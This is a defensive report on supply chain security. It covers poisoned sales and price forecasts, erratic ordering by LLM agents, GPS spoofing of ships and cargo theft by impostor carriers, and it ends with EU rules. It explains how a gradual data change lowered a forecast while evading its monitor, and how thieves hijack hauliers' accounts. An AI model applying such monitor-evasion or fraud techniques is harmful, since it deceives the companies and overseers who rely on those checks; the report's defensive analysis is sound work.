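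Sharing sales figures helps more when the false record enters further up the chain. If someone fakes a distributor's order for 100 pumps but the sales figures stay correct, the pump maker's target doesn't change. The pump maker orders 100 extra castings instead of 180, and the foundry orders 100 extra instead of 324. But a false sale in the shared figures reaches every business in the same week, so the companies should agree on who can edit those figures and how to correct them.

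### Lowering a forecast without setting off an alarm

Published attacks on stock decisions are rare. In the clearest example, *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models*, Naveiro (2021) simulated a supermarket that uses 70 days of sales to decide how much of a product to stock for the coming weekend. With the true sales figures, the best choice was 136 units.

The supermarket also had a monitor that compared the forecasting model's predictions with an alternative model's each day. It raised an alarm if the forecasting model had done much worse than the alternative over any recent run of days. A sudden drop in sales would have triggered the alarm.

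The attacker could change the last three weeks of sales figures, and lowered those for the three weekends in gradual steps. The model adapted to each step, so the next one didn't look surprising. The recommended stock fell from 136 to 116 units, and the monitor's reading hardly changed. Naveiro describes the goal as a cut of at least 20%, but this cut is about 15%, so he may have meant 20 units.

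He also tried an attack that kept the total change to the data as small as possible. It reached 116 units too, but it would have set off the monitor. A larger change that follows a believable trend may therefore attract less attention than a smaller one.

Naveiro's attacker knew the model, the monitor and the true sales, which an insider would be more likely to know than an outsider. The supermarket could also have caught the attack without statistics, by counting its stock before ordering. If the records show 60 fewer sales than were made, they also show 60 more units in stock than are on the shelf.

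Newer attacks on retail or stock forecasts are hard to find, though a short search may have missed some. Recent work concentrates on electricity. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Load Forecasting* (2025) describes a method for finding the few data points that most distort a forecast of electricity demand, then traces the error through to the plan for restoring power after a blackout. A supply chain team could do something similar by changing one sales record at a time in a copy of its system and noting which changes affect orders most.

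### Why the direction of an error matters

Some factories save money by running more in hours when they expect electricity to be cheap. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, tested the effect of manipulating the price forecast behind such a schedule. Their model predicted German electricity prices from the previous day's prices and forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine. The attacker had white-box access to the model and altered those inputs.

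The researchers compared two attacks. One pushed the predicted prices as far as possible from the original forecast, which often raised or lowered prices for the whole day. The other tried to flip the day's prices around their average, so that expensive hours looked cheap. The first attack produced forecast errors two to three times as large, but the second cost the factory more.

For example, suppose a plant has to choose between two hours whose true prices are €60 and €100. If the forecast is €140 and €180, it is wrong by €80 in both hours, but the plant still picks the cheaper one. With a forecast of €100 and €60, the error is only €40 in each hour, yet the plant picks the more expensive one.

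Kortmann and Cramer simulated four processes that use large amounts of electricity. The table shows the effect of the flipping attack in November 2024. The researchers considered changes of up to about a tenth of a standard deviation hard to notice. The last column uses changes five times as large.

| Process | Monthly saving without an attack | Extra cost, hard-to-notice attack | Extra cost, obvious attack |
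|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

All four kept more than 90% of their savings under the hard-to-notice attack. Only the obvious attack on the aluminium plant cost more than the flexible schedule saved. The damage was also lower in summer, because solar power made the daily price pattern so strong that it was hard to reverse.

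These results are fairly reassuring for electricity scheduling, but they don't set an upper limit on the damage an attack could do. The researchers looked at the altered data themselves to judge what people would notice, and didn't test anyone. They also expect that attacks tailored more closely to the schedule could cost more, while an attacker without white-box access would usually achieve less.

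If someone moves 100 units of recorded demand from one brake bracket to another, total demand is still correct, but the company will run short of one part and have too many of the other. A low average forecast error can hide this, so planners should also calculate the cost of each week's error by comparing the actual order with the one that true demand would have produced.

### When language models place the orders

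LLM agents can create a bullwhip effect without false data or changing demand. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, tested this with the Beer Game, a classroom exercise. Four players each run one business in a supply chain made up of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much to order from the next one up. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and deliveries take weeks to arrive. Each week, a case in stock costs $0.50 and a case owed to a customer costs $1.

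In the researchers' version, an LLM agent played each role. Customers first bought four cases a week, then eight. No attacker was involved. The team compared the agents' games with past games played by more than 100 Georgia Tech students.

The agents could beat the students in the 20-week game, but the size of the gain depends on whether they are compared with the average or the median team. Student teams spent $3,207 on average, after the researchers left out one team with extreme costs. A few very expensive games still pull up that average, and the median team spent $1,735. The best agent set-up spent $652, about 80% less than the average and 62% less than the median. The paper's text credits this result to Qwen-3 4B, while its detailed table lists Qwen2.5 3B. GPT-5 mini, without any help, spent $2,142, which is less than the students' average but more than their median.

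Average cost also doesn't show how much the agents varied. The researchers ran a 25-week game 30 times for each model with the same demand and prompt.

| Model | Average cost | Most expensive game | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a budget limit | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
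| Qwen-3 4B after joint training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

Long and colleagues call the underlying problem agent bullwhip. To measure it, they compare orders for the same week across repeated games, rather than from week to week within one game as for the ordinary bullwhip effect. Agent bullwhip occurs if the variance between games grows from one business to the next up the chain, or from one week to the next within the same business. In the Qwen games, the retailer's orders hardly differed from game to game, while the distributor's and the factory's differed greatly.

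The team separate the total variance of an order into two parts:

total variance = variance caused by customer demand + variance that remains when demand is fixed

To isolate the second part, they kept customer demand at four cases a week, but the factory's orders still varied widely between games. They explain this with a simplified mathematical model, in which an agent's random variation enters the next agent's forecast just as a change in real demand does, so the same factor amplifies both. If each target covers four weeks of demand, the forecast gives the latest week a weight of 20%, and each agent's target varies randomly by about ten cases, the factory's orders will vary by at least about 100 cases.

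A common way to make a language model's answers more stable is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. The researchers tried this with 10 and with 100 answers for each order, and the games varied as much as before. This method can't correct a mistake that appears in most of the answers, and the researchers attribute the result to consistent mistakes, such as overreacting to unfilled orders and ignoring goods already on the way.

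A budget limit worked much better. It lowered the average cost by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, mainly by stopping huge orders when stock ran out. In the longer game with Qwen-3 4B, it cut the cost of the worst run by 45%. But the researchers set the limit at twice the game's total customer demand, which a real company wouldn't know in advance.

Further training gave the best results. The team simulated groups of games with random demand and trained the model to prefer the decisions that led to lower costs. This worked only when one model learned from the costs of all four businesses. Agents trained only on their own costs did worse than agents with no training. Separate companies may not want to share their costs, so limits are the more realistic option for most of them.

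*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found the bullwhip effect in all five models tested in a similar game. It measured the effect by dividing the standard deviation of demand at one business by that at the business below it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest values, 19.2 and 28.6. The simple five-week rule gives about 2, although the conditions were different.

Showing the agents more about their partners reduced Qwen-2.5's ratios from 13.8 to 4.5 and from 23.1 to 10.7. GPT-4o's ratio fell almost to zero, but only because the model began to copy its partners. An agent that does this might pass on a false order as readily as a real one. Long and colleagues found that sharing current customer demand cut costs for all four models they tested, by 7% to 38%. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of it helped GPT-4o mini further but made the more advanced models do worse than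 with current demand alone.

The models in both studies are small or no longer new, so today's strongest models may order more steadily. The findings still matter for security because a false order is harder to notice when an agent's orders normally swing widely. A company that wants to notice tampering has to make the agent's ordering steadier first.

### Checking demand against other evidence

Real demand shows up in shipping, stock and payment records as well as in sales records. Someone who fakes a sales record would have to fake the others too, which is much harder if different people or companies keep them.

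| False or misleading record | Evidence that should disagree | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| A sale that never happened | No shipment, and a count finds too much stock | Within days |
| A real sale missing from the records | A count finds too little stock | At the next count |
| A duplicated order | The customer's order number appears twice | Immediately |
| A sham order from an outsider | No deposit, and no confirmation from a contact already on file | Before the plant buys materials |
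| A real customer ordering more than it needs | The customer's own sales, or its history of cancellations | If the customer shares them, or after several orders |

Payments are strong evidence of a sale but often arrive too late. If customers have 60 days to pay and deliveries take four weeks, the payment may arrive about a month after the stock ordered in response to the sale. Shipments are therefore better for weekly checks, though payments work well for monthly ones.

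The distributor could go further and forecast from shipments alone. But when a product is out of stock, shipments fall even though customers still want it, so the forecast would fall too. In those weeks the software should use orders that the distributor has confirmed with the customer.

It also isn't practical to confirm every order. The distributor could start by confirming orders from new customers and orders that would change its next purchase by more than, say, 5%. For regular customers, it could use their order history. If a customer usually cancels 30% of what it orders, the forecast should count only 70% of its orders until the goods leave the warehouse.

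### Finding slow drift as well as sudden jumps

Most checks look for jumps, such as a rise of more than 10% in a week. A false record that grows by 2% a week never reaches that limit, but after ten weeks it is 22% too high. To catch it, the software can keep a running total of how far demand exceeds a fixed reference:

new total = old total + this week's demand − reference − allowance (or 0 if the result is negative)

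With a reference of 1,000 pumps and an allowance of 25, ordinary variation mostly cancels out. If recorded demand grows by 2% a week with no other variation, the total passes 250 in the sixth week, when demand is about 13% too high. A second total can check for slow falls like the one in Naveiro's supermarket.

As with inspection scores, the reference shouldn't move with the data, so the current forecast is unsuitable. Figures the company has already confirmed against payments, such as those for the same weeks last year, are better. Real demand also drifts, so an alarm is only a reason to check the records against shipments and stock.

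### When an order limit does harm

A hard limit on each weekly order has two weaknesses. The first is that it may only delay part of the order. If the rule sets an order of 1,800 pumps and the limit is 1,300, stock remains 500 pumps below the target, and the software will try to order them the following week. So the company also needs a limit on the total over several weeks, as with an agent's spending.

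The other weakness is that a limit restricts orders in a real surge as well as a false one. Suppose the same distributor has a safety stock of 2,500 pumps, and real demand rises from 1,000 to 1,500 a week and stays there. New orders take four weeks to arrive, so the stock will fall to 500 before the choice of ordering rule makes any difference.

| Ordering rule | Extra order after a false sale of 100 | Stock after a real rise to 1,500 a week |
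|---|---|---|
| Five-week average | 180 | Falls to 500, recovers by week 9 |
| Five-week average, limit of 1,300 a week | 180 | Runs out in week 7 |
| The same, with the limit lifted after two orders | 180 | Falls to 100, then recovers |
| 20-week average | 120 | Falls to 500, recovers by week 24 |
| Fixed target | 100 | Falls to 500 and stays there |

The limit of 1,300 doesn't reduce the order for 1,180 that results from the false sale, but it causes a shortage when demand really rises. A limit of 1,100 would trim the false order but make the shortage worse. With Lee and Park's pricing agents, too, price limits helped much less than removing the misleading remark.

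A limit should therefore hold an order for review rather than cut it without telling anyone. In this example, a planner has two weeks to decide. If the distributor lifts the limit only after the third order, it runs out of stock anyway. Once the limit is lifted, the software orders 3,100 pumps at once to catch up, and the pump maker may mistake this for another jump in demand. The distributor should tell the pump maker why the order is so large, and could spread it over a few weeks if stock allows.

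If the previous checks show that shipments have risen along with orders, and regular customers confirm that they need more, the surge is probably real. If the extra demand comes from one new customer who hasn't paid a deposit, the planner can delay the order. The company should also review its limits before expected rises in demand, such as planned promotions and seasonal peaks.

### A simple rule to fall back on

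When staff stop trusting a forecast or an agent, a fixed stock target is a good fallback for placing orders. Each week the company orders just enough to bring stock back to the same level, so its order equals last week's demand. Chen and Drezner's team point out that this rule causes no bullwhip effect, because constantly updating the target is what amplifies demand. A false sale of 100 units adds 100 units to the order at every business in the chain that uses the rule.

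The fallback should take last week's demand from shipments or a stock count, because the order records may be the source of the error. It should also run on a separate spreadsheet or program that the agent can't change.

A fixed target becomes less safe the longer the company uses it. In the example above, the distributor would have only 500 pumps of safety stock after the rise to 1,500 a week. If demand doubled to 2,000, the distributor would run out in the third week. A planner should recalculate the target about once a month, and sooner after a confirmed change in demand.

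For permanent use, engineers have designed rules that respond to changes without amplifying them as much. Many come from control theory, which also deals with systems such as thermostats and autopilots. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) traces them to 1982 and cites a project that removed the bullwhip effect from a worldwide printer toner supply chain. One common approach is to close only part of the gap to the target each week, which makes orders steadier but slower to respond.

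The company should decide in advance what triggers the switch, for example a drift alarm that nobody can explain within two days, or sales records that differ from shipments by more than 5%. Staff should practise switching a few times a year on a limited range of products. Otherwise they may discover during an incident that the target is two years out of date.

### Replaying past shocks

Before relying on any of these controls, the company can run its ordering system on old data and compare the results with what happened. Useful periods to test include a promotion, a supplier's shutdown, the sudden loss of a large customer and any week when a duplicated order caused trouble. Staff should run the test on a copy of the system that can't send orders.

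They should then add false records to the same data. One test could insert a single order worth 10% of a week's sales, another could add a rise of 2% a week, and a third could move demand from one product to another. Logistics Viewpoints' *Secure by Design*, a trade article, recommends similar exercises with corrupted data and clear rules for when people can override an agent, but reports no results. For each test, the company should record the largest order, the lowest stock, the extra cost and the time until a person or system raised an alarm.

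The same set of tests should include real surges in demand, because a system that never orders much can pass every test that uses false records. If the limits would have left the company short during a past surge, they are too tight or the review takes too long.

An ordinary ordering rule gives the same result every time, so one run per test is enough, but an LLM agent needs many because its results can vary. The company should judge the agent by its worst runs as well as its average. At 95% confidence, 30 runs without a serious mistake show only that such mistakes happen in fewer than about one run in ten. If such a mistake could stop a customer's production line, a person should keep approving the agent's larger orders.

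## False positions, carriers and delivery records in transport

Ordering software relies on arrival times, which transport tools estimate from live data about ships, trucks and ports. In 2026, interference disrupted satellite navigation on hundreds of ships a day in and around the Persian Gulf. In North America, thieves stole freight by posing as haulage companies. The reports on both problems describe misled crews, data firms, brokers and drivers, but no AI tool that made a wrong decision. But routing and arrival-time tools use the same data, so the same errors can reach them.

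### The data behind an arrival time

An arrival-time tool estimates when a shipment will arrive, and a routing tool chooses the carrier and the route. Some tools also act on their results. Logistics Viewpoints' *AI in Transportation* (2026), an enthusiastic trade article, describes AI that monitors shipments, flags closed routes, suggests new ones and reassigns loads.

| Data | What the tool uses it for | Who can falsify or block it |
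|---|---|---|
| Satellite position of a ship, truck or container | The distance still to go | Armed forces with powerful transmitters, or a driver with a small jammer |
| Ship identification signal | The ship's name, position, course and speed | The crew, or anyone who disturbs the ship's satellite receiver |
| Carrier identity | Who may collect the load | A thief who takes over a carrier's accounts or buys the company |
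| Scans at depots and on delivery | Whether the load has left, changed vehicles or arrived | Drivers, depot staff or anyone with their login |
| Port status | Whether to send ships and trucks there | Port staff, or someone who breaks into their systems |

The first two rows usually depend on the same source. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed, as Windward's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026) explains. The position normally comes from the ship's own satellite receiver, so a false satellite signal causes the same error in both rows.

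### Ships that appear in the wrong place

Jamming drowns out the satellite signal, so the receiver loses its position, which is obvious to software. Spoofing sends imitation signals that make the receiver calculate a false position. Spoofing is the harder problem for software because a false position looks like any other.

Disruptions to satellite navigation and false ship positions became common around the Strait of Hormuz after war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* reports that analysts at Starboard Maritime Intelligence found navigation problems on at least 1,000 ships, and tracks that ran in straight lines across open water and even land. On 10 March, the tracking platform MarineTraffic showed ships near the United Arab Emirates sailing in straight lines towards the strait, although they were not following those tracks.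 Schuler (2026), in *Electronic Fog of War*, also reports more than 600 disruptions to satellite navigation in the area within 24 hours.

The interference continued for months. An expert from Satellite Applications Catapult told a UK parliamentary hearing that jamming had affected 970 ships a day in the strait in June, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026).

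The 970 probably includes ships at anchor and in the wider Gulf, since it can't be the number of ships passing through. UKMTO, a British office that relays security warnings to shipping, published counts in its *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) that average about 21 full passages a day between early June and early July.

UKMTO based its counts on AIS signals alone, which can miss much of the traffic. The Joint Maritime Information Center's update of 24 September (JMIC, 2026) compared independent tracking data, which showed single-digit numbers of ships passing in both directions, with US naval data, which showed about 30 passages a day. A routing tool that used ship signals to determine whether the strait was open could therefore have treated a reduced flow as an almost complete stop. A ship's identity can also be wrong, and UKMTO marks several ships' flags as false, including flags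 of Senegal, Mali and Madagascar.

The documented consequences fall mostly on crews and data firms. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency warned ships to make sure they could navigate without GPS, and an EU maritime security centre advised crews to rely more on radar and what they could see. Schuler reports that Kpler, which analyses energy shipments, added monitoring to filter out false positions.

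The National calls Iran the main source of the interference. The Insider's report points to coastal states more generally, possibly including the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and notes that jamming can hinder satellite-guided weapons. A manufacturer can therefore lose track of its cargo even when nobody is targeting it.

### Thieves who pose as carriers

Freight thieves, by contrast, choose their victims. The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026) describes how they pose as a freight broker and send a haulier a link that installs remote-control software. They use the haulier's accounts to bid for real loads, which they pass to drivers who may not know about the theft. They alter the shipping papers, change the destination and steal the goods for resale. The haulier may learn of this only when brokers ask about missing loads.

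The thieves also change the haulier's contact details in the US regulator's register, and update its insurance record so that the haulier can accept loads it previously refused. Software that checks a haulier's contact details against the register would therefore find a match. The FBI notice doesn't mention an attack on any AI tool, and the scheme works even where no AI is used.

Verisk CargoNet's *Cargo theft losses surge to estimated $725 million in 2025* (2026) gives the same annual figures as the FBI, so the two count as one source. CargoNet's *Cargo theft losses more than double to $304 million in Q2* adds a separate count of fictitious pickups, in which someone collects a load under false pretences. FreightWaves' *Cargo theft dips in Q1, but fraud schemes surge, report says* gives the security firm Overhaul's own count.

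| Measure | Latest figure | Change from a year earlier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses from all cargo theft, US and Canada, 2025 | Nearly $725 million | +60% | Verisk CargoNet |
| Confirmed cargo thefts, US and Canada, 2025 | 2,646 | +18% | Verisk CargoNet |
| Deceptive pickups, US, first quarter of 2026 | Not given | +31% | FreightWaves |
| Fictitious pickups, second quarter of 2026 | 158 | −4% | Verisk CargoNet |
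| All supply chain crime incidents, US and Canada, third quarter of 2026 | 547 | −33% | Verisk |

The $725 million covers every kind of cargo theft, so it overstates what impostors took. Fictitious pickups made up about 23% of the 677 incidents CargoNet recorded in the second quarter of 2026. The two counts cover different quarters and may define the crime differently, so it is unclear whether fictitious pickups are becoming more common. Overhaul also cites an industry estimate that six or seven thefts go unreported for each one reported.

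The best-known defence is to call the carrier before releasing the goods. The phone number should come from an earlier job, since a thief may control the e-mail address and the carrier's register entry. At a dock that loads 20 trucks a day, five-minute calls would take an hour and 40 minutes a day. That is a lot of time for cheap loads, but the average theft in 2025 cost about $274,000.

Calling a carrier doesn't help if a thief owns it. Truck News' *CargoNet observes thefts declining in Q1, but it's not the full story* reports that criminal networks are buying legitimate carriers, partly through social media. A shipper should therefore treat a carrier as new if its owner, contact details or insurance changed recently, and give it low-value loads first.

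Dock staff should then photograph the driver's licence, number plate and truck number and compare them with the booking. Because thieves also change destinations after pickup, any new delivery address needs a similar call to the customer. Keith Lewis of CargoNet wants identity checks from booking to delivery, not only when the shipper chooses a carrier.

### How a false delay becomes a real one

An article from the U.S. Army explains that a routing problem is usually a network in which each link between two places has a cost or a risk. The software adds up these values along each path and picks the path with the lowest total. As with the electricity forecasts, a false value matters only if it changes which path the software picks. Suppose a delivery costs €900 through one port and €1,100 through another. A false report of a delay costing €150 at the first port wouldn't change the route, but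 a false report of one costing €300 would send the truck through the second port and waste €200.

False arrival times can do more damage because other bookings depend on them. Suppose the brake-part maker has castings on a ship sailing at 16 nautical miles an hour, and a spoofed signal shows the ship 240 nautical miles farther from port than it is.

| | True position | False position |
|---|---|---|
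| Distance to port | 480 nautical miles | 720 nautical miles |
| Time to port | 30 hours | 45 hours |
| Unloading and trucking | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Arrival at the plant | In 42 hours | In 57 hours |
| Castings in stock run out | In 50 hours | In 50 hours |

The tool predicts that the line will stop for seven hours. It cancels the truck and orders castings by air. The ship arrives on time, but no truck is waiting, and the next one is available a day later. The castings reach the plant after 66 hours instead of 42, so the plant now needs the air freight that the tool ordered by mistake. If the containers were due to continue by train, they would miss that connection too.

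If the ship instead appears closer than it is, the truck waits at the port and the plant may run out of castings without warning. A false delivery scan has a similar effect, because the software counts castings that never arrived and orders too few. Repeated false delays can also inflate orders by lengthening the delivery time in the ordering rule.

The documented interference shows that false positions reach tracking data, but not how much they threw off any particular tool's arrival times. A company can measure this effect with a replay like the one for its ordering system, in which staff move one ship, close one port or delete one scan at a time in the data.

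### Checks before a costly diversion

The cheapest check is whether the reported movement is physically possible:

implied speed = distance between two positions ÷ time between them

If a ship's reported positions are 40 nautical miles apart after 30 minutes, its implied speed is 80 knots. Even fast container ships reach only about 25 knots, so at least one position or time must be wrong, or two ships are using the same identity. Checking the speed doesn't show which explanation is correct. The reports also need to be far enough apart in time. If they are only a minute apart, an error of one kilometre adds about 32 knots to the implied speed and would cause many false alarms.

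A sudden shift of 240 nautical miles would fail this test, but a spoofed signal that showed the brake-part maker's ship sailing at 10 knots instead of 16 would pass it, even though the position would be wrong by the same 240 miles after 40 hours. Software should also look for tracks that cross land, many ships that shift at the same moment, and movement that doesn't match the direction a ship reports it is facing. MarineTraffic identified the false tracks of 10 March from this kind of mismatch and from the movements of other vessels.

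Catching slow errors requires a source that doesn't depend on the same signal. A satellite tracker on the container won't help if interference affects the whole area. The port's radar or a call to the port agent can provide a better check on a ship's position. For a truck, the check could be a toll record or the driver's location on the mobile network, and for a delivery, the customer's own count of what arrived. The carrier should not be the only source for both the delivery scan and its confirmation.

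While sources disagree, the tool should use the last position that staff trust and give a range of arrival times. If the maker's ship is 480 nautical miles away and sails at 12 to 18 knots, the castings will reach the plant in about 39 to 52 hours. Stock lasts 50 hours, so the planner sees a small risk of a short stoppage instead of a firm forecast of seven lost hours.

The planner also has time to check. If air freight takes 36 hours, the maker can wait 14 hours before ordering it. Until then the tool should keep the truck booked, and someone should call the port agent. If nobody can confirm the ship's position in time, the planner has to compare the €40,000 cost of air freight with the €70,000 cost of a stoppage. The emergency order is worth placing only if the chance of a stoppage is above about 57%.

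Requiring approval for every change would make the tool much less useful. It could make cheap, reversible changes on its own, such as moving a delivery slot by an hour, but need confirmation to cancel transport or order air freight. In areas with long periods of interference, staff who receive the same alarm every day may start approving diversions without checking, so the company should switch to reports from ports there until the signals become reliable again.

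### When a random route helps

These checks don't protect a shipment whose true route an attacker can predict. Suppose an attacker watches a shipper's trips and can disrupt one of two routes before each trip. A shipment loses 10 if it is disrupted on route A, 20 if it is disrupted on route B, and nothing otherwise. If the shipper always uses A, the attacker always disrupts A, and the shipper loses 10 each time.

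If the shipper instead uses A with probability p, the expected losses are:

loss if the observer disrupts A = 10 × p

loss if the observer disrupts B = 20 × (1 − p)

The observer will choose the larger of the two, so the shipper does best by making them equal. That gives p = 2/3 and an expected loss of about 6.7 whichever route the observer disrupts. Tossing a coin would be no better than always using A, because the observer would disrupt B and cause an expected loss of 20 × 1/2 = 10.

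The choice must be random, because an observer could learn a fixed pattern such as two trips on A and one on B, even though it has the right proportions. The method also fails if the observer sees the booking or follows the truck, and it doesn't protect against a thief who is driving the load.

For most manufacturers, randomising routes probably costs more than it saves. If route B costs 1 more per trip, using it a third of the time adds an average of 0.33 per trip. Randomising lowers the loss from an attack by about 3.3, so it is worthwhile only if an observer tries to disrupt more than one trip in ten. Attacks that frequent are plausible for a military convoy or for valuable goods on a road known for hijackings, but not for ordinary castings.

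### What US Transportation Command deployed

US Transportation Command (TRANSCOM), which moves troops and cargo for the US military, has a stronger reason to be unpredictable. Its commander, General Randall Reed, warned the Senate Armed Services Committee in a written statement on 12 March that adversaries will track the command's ships and aircraft to target them (Reed, 2026, *Statement of General Randall Reed*). He wrote that TRANSCOM was using AI models in fuel management, budgeting and operations, where they help predict transport demand and manage capacity. He called for the ability to reroute during a mission but did not mention random routes.

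At a conference on 22 September, Reed said that "AI allows us to randomize routes", according to DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026). He also warned that adversaries could manipulate algorithms and lead planners into catastrophic decisions. The article doesn't name a routing system or give a start date or results, and it presents random routing partly as something that troops skilled in AI would help the command achieve. A day later, Daws (2026) used the headline *U.S. TRANSCOM deploys randomised AI to secure military logistics*, which treats random routing as already deployed, but Reed's reported words don't establish that.

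The evidence for other tools is better. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that after Spain closed its airspace in March, TRANSCOM used AI to work out how much capacity it had to move tanker aircraft elsewhere. In *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026), Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, said that specialists built about 33 apps in the first two weeks of the Iran war. One summarised diplomatic cables about matters such as access to bases and airspace. Another took about 15 seconds to produce a daily summary of movements and late arrivals, a job that had kept four or five people busy for hours.

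The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* reports that about half of those tools remain in use, but it found no independent confirmation of the number. Samuelson said many details of the others are classified, so they could include a route randomiser. No public account identifies one or reports whether random routes reduced losses, and the figures for time saved come from the command itself.

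## What law, standards and official guidance require

No single law covers the manipulation of AI in factories. Product-safety law regulates some of the AI, while quality standards and liability law hold the manufacturer responsible for the part no matter how it was inspected. Security agencies also offer non-binding advice. The EU's AI Act currently adds little for the brake-part maker, whose duties to customers and car-safety regulators matter more.

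Several EU deadlines fall close together.

| EU rule | Applies from | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | 11 September 2026 | Makers of connected hardware and software |
| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Makers of products and components |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Makers of machines |
| AI Act, high-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Developers and users of those systems |
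| Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | 11 December 2027 | Makers of connected hardware and software |
| AI Act, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Developers and users of those systems |

### When inspection AI counts as a safety component

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places its heaviest duties on developers of high-risk systems, who must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Article 15 also requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning and inputs designed to fool a model. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties to the two AI Act dates above. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*.

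AI in products is high-risk only if it meets two conditions in Article 6(1). First, it must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or be such a product itself. Second, those laws must require an outside body to assess the product's conformity. Under the amended definition, a safety component is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or would endanger them if it failed.

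The Omnibus added an exemption for AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, but it doesn't apply if a failure would endanger health and safety. It therefore covers a camera that checks the colour of a bracket's paint, but not one that looks for cracks in brake brackets. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count false negatives as failures, so a missed crack would be one. They don't count purely financial loss as a danger to health and safety, so a wrong forecast that only causes overstocking doesn't qualify.

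Losing the exemption doesn't by itself make the crack-detecting camera high-risk. Under the Act, a safety component must be part of a product or AI system, and the Commission's draft describes it as part, or intended to be part, of the regulated product. The camera stays in the plant when the bracket leaves, so it isn't part of the bracket or the car. It may be part of an inspection machine, but a missed crack doesn't endanger anyone working at that machine. In one of the Commission's examples, by contrast, the AI is inside a household gas appliance, where a failure could produce carbon monoxide.

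The opposite view can also be argued. The new Article 6(1b) covers AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety, without repeating that they must be part of a product, and a court could read that broadly. The draft guidelines date from May, before the Omnibus became law. The Commission's general chapter, *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), says that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The final version was due by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

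This dispute matters less for the brake-part maker, because the Act's high-risk duties would not apply directly to its camera whether a court treated it as part of the car or of the inspection machine. Those duties apply directly only to products under the laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I, such as lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices. Cars and aircraft are in Section B, and the Omnibus moved machinery to that section too. Similar duties for Section B products will come through each sector's own rules. A maker of lifts or pressure vessels can't rely on this, so it should record how it classified its inspection AI and why.

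Article 4 already requires every company that uses AI at work, whatever the risk, to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, although the Omnibus removed any need to guarantee a particular level. The brake-part maker could, for example, teach its inspectors what the score means and which defects the model tends to miss.

### Is supplier selection high-risk?

ProcurementAIAgents.com's *Procurement AI Governance, Risk & Compliance Framework 2026* (2026) claims that AI used to qualify and select suppliers is high-risk under the Act because it governs access to economic opportunity. The Act's text doesn't support this as a general rule.

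Annex III lists the stand-alone uses of AI that can be high-risk. *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, by the law firm William Fry, summarises them as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The list doesn't include choosing business suppliers or access to economic opportunity in general.

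The nearest entries in Annex III protect individual people. One covers the creditworthiness of natural persons, and another covers recruitment, including access to self-employment. Annex III therefore does not cover a tool that ranks foundries, but it might cover one that chooses among self-employed lorry drivers. A transport department should check this before it uses software to choose owner-drivers.

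A company is still responsible for what an unregulated tool does. Mondaq gives the example of a retailer whose AI chooses a supplier that breaks the rules. The retailer may face penalties or contract disputes even if no employee approved the choice.

### Machines, software and networks

The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) would cover a conveyor, camera and sorting gate sold together as a machine. It protects people from injury by the machine, such as a hand crushed in the gate, but does not address whether the machine lets a cracked bracket through. The manufacturer must protect software and data critical to the machine's safety against accidental or deliberate corruption. A learning system that stops the gate when a hand comes near may also need an outside assessment.

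Under the Omnibus, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the existing safety requirements apply in full even though harmonised standards for AI aren't available yet. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until the harmonised ones are available.

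The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) applies to companies that sell products with digital elements, such as the camera vendor. It does not cover an iron bracket, which has no digital elements, and it generally does not cover a system that the plant builds only for its own use. Since September 2026, vendors have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a weakness in their product. They must also inform affected users, so the plant should keep its contact details current with its vendors.

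The plant's own network falls under another law, the NIS2 Directive (2022/2555), which countries apply through national legislation. It covers medium-sized and large makers of vehicle parts, among others. These companies must manage cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers, and give an early warning of significant incidents within 24 hours. NIS2 doesn't prescribe a test for altered inspection pictures, but a company that knows such pictures could let cracked brackets pass inspection would find it hard to justify leaving them out of its risk assessment.

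### The part remains the maker's responsibility

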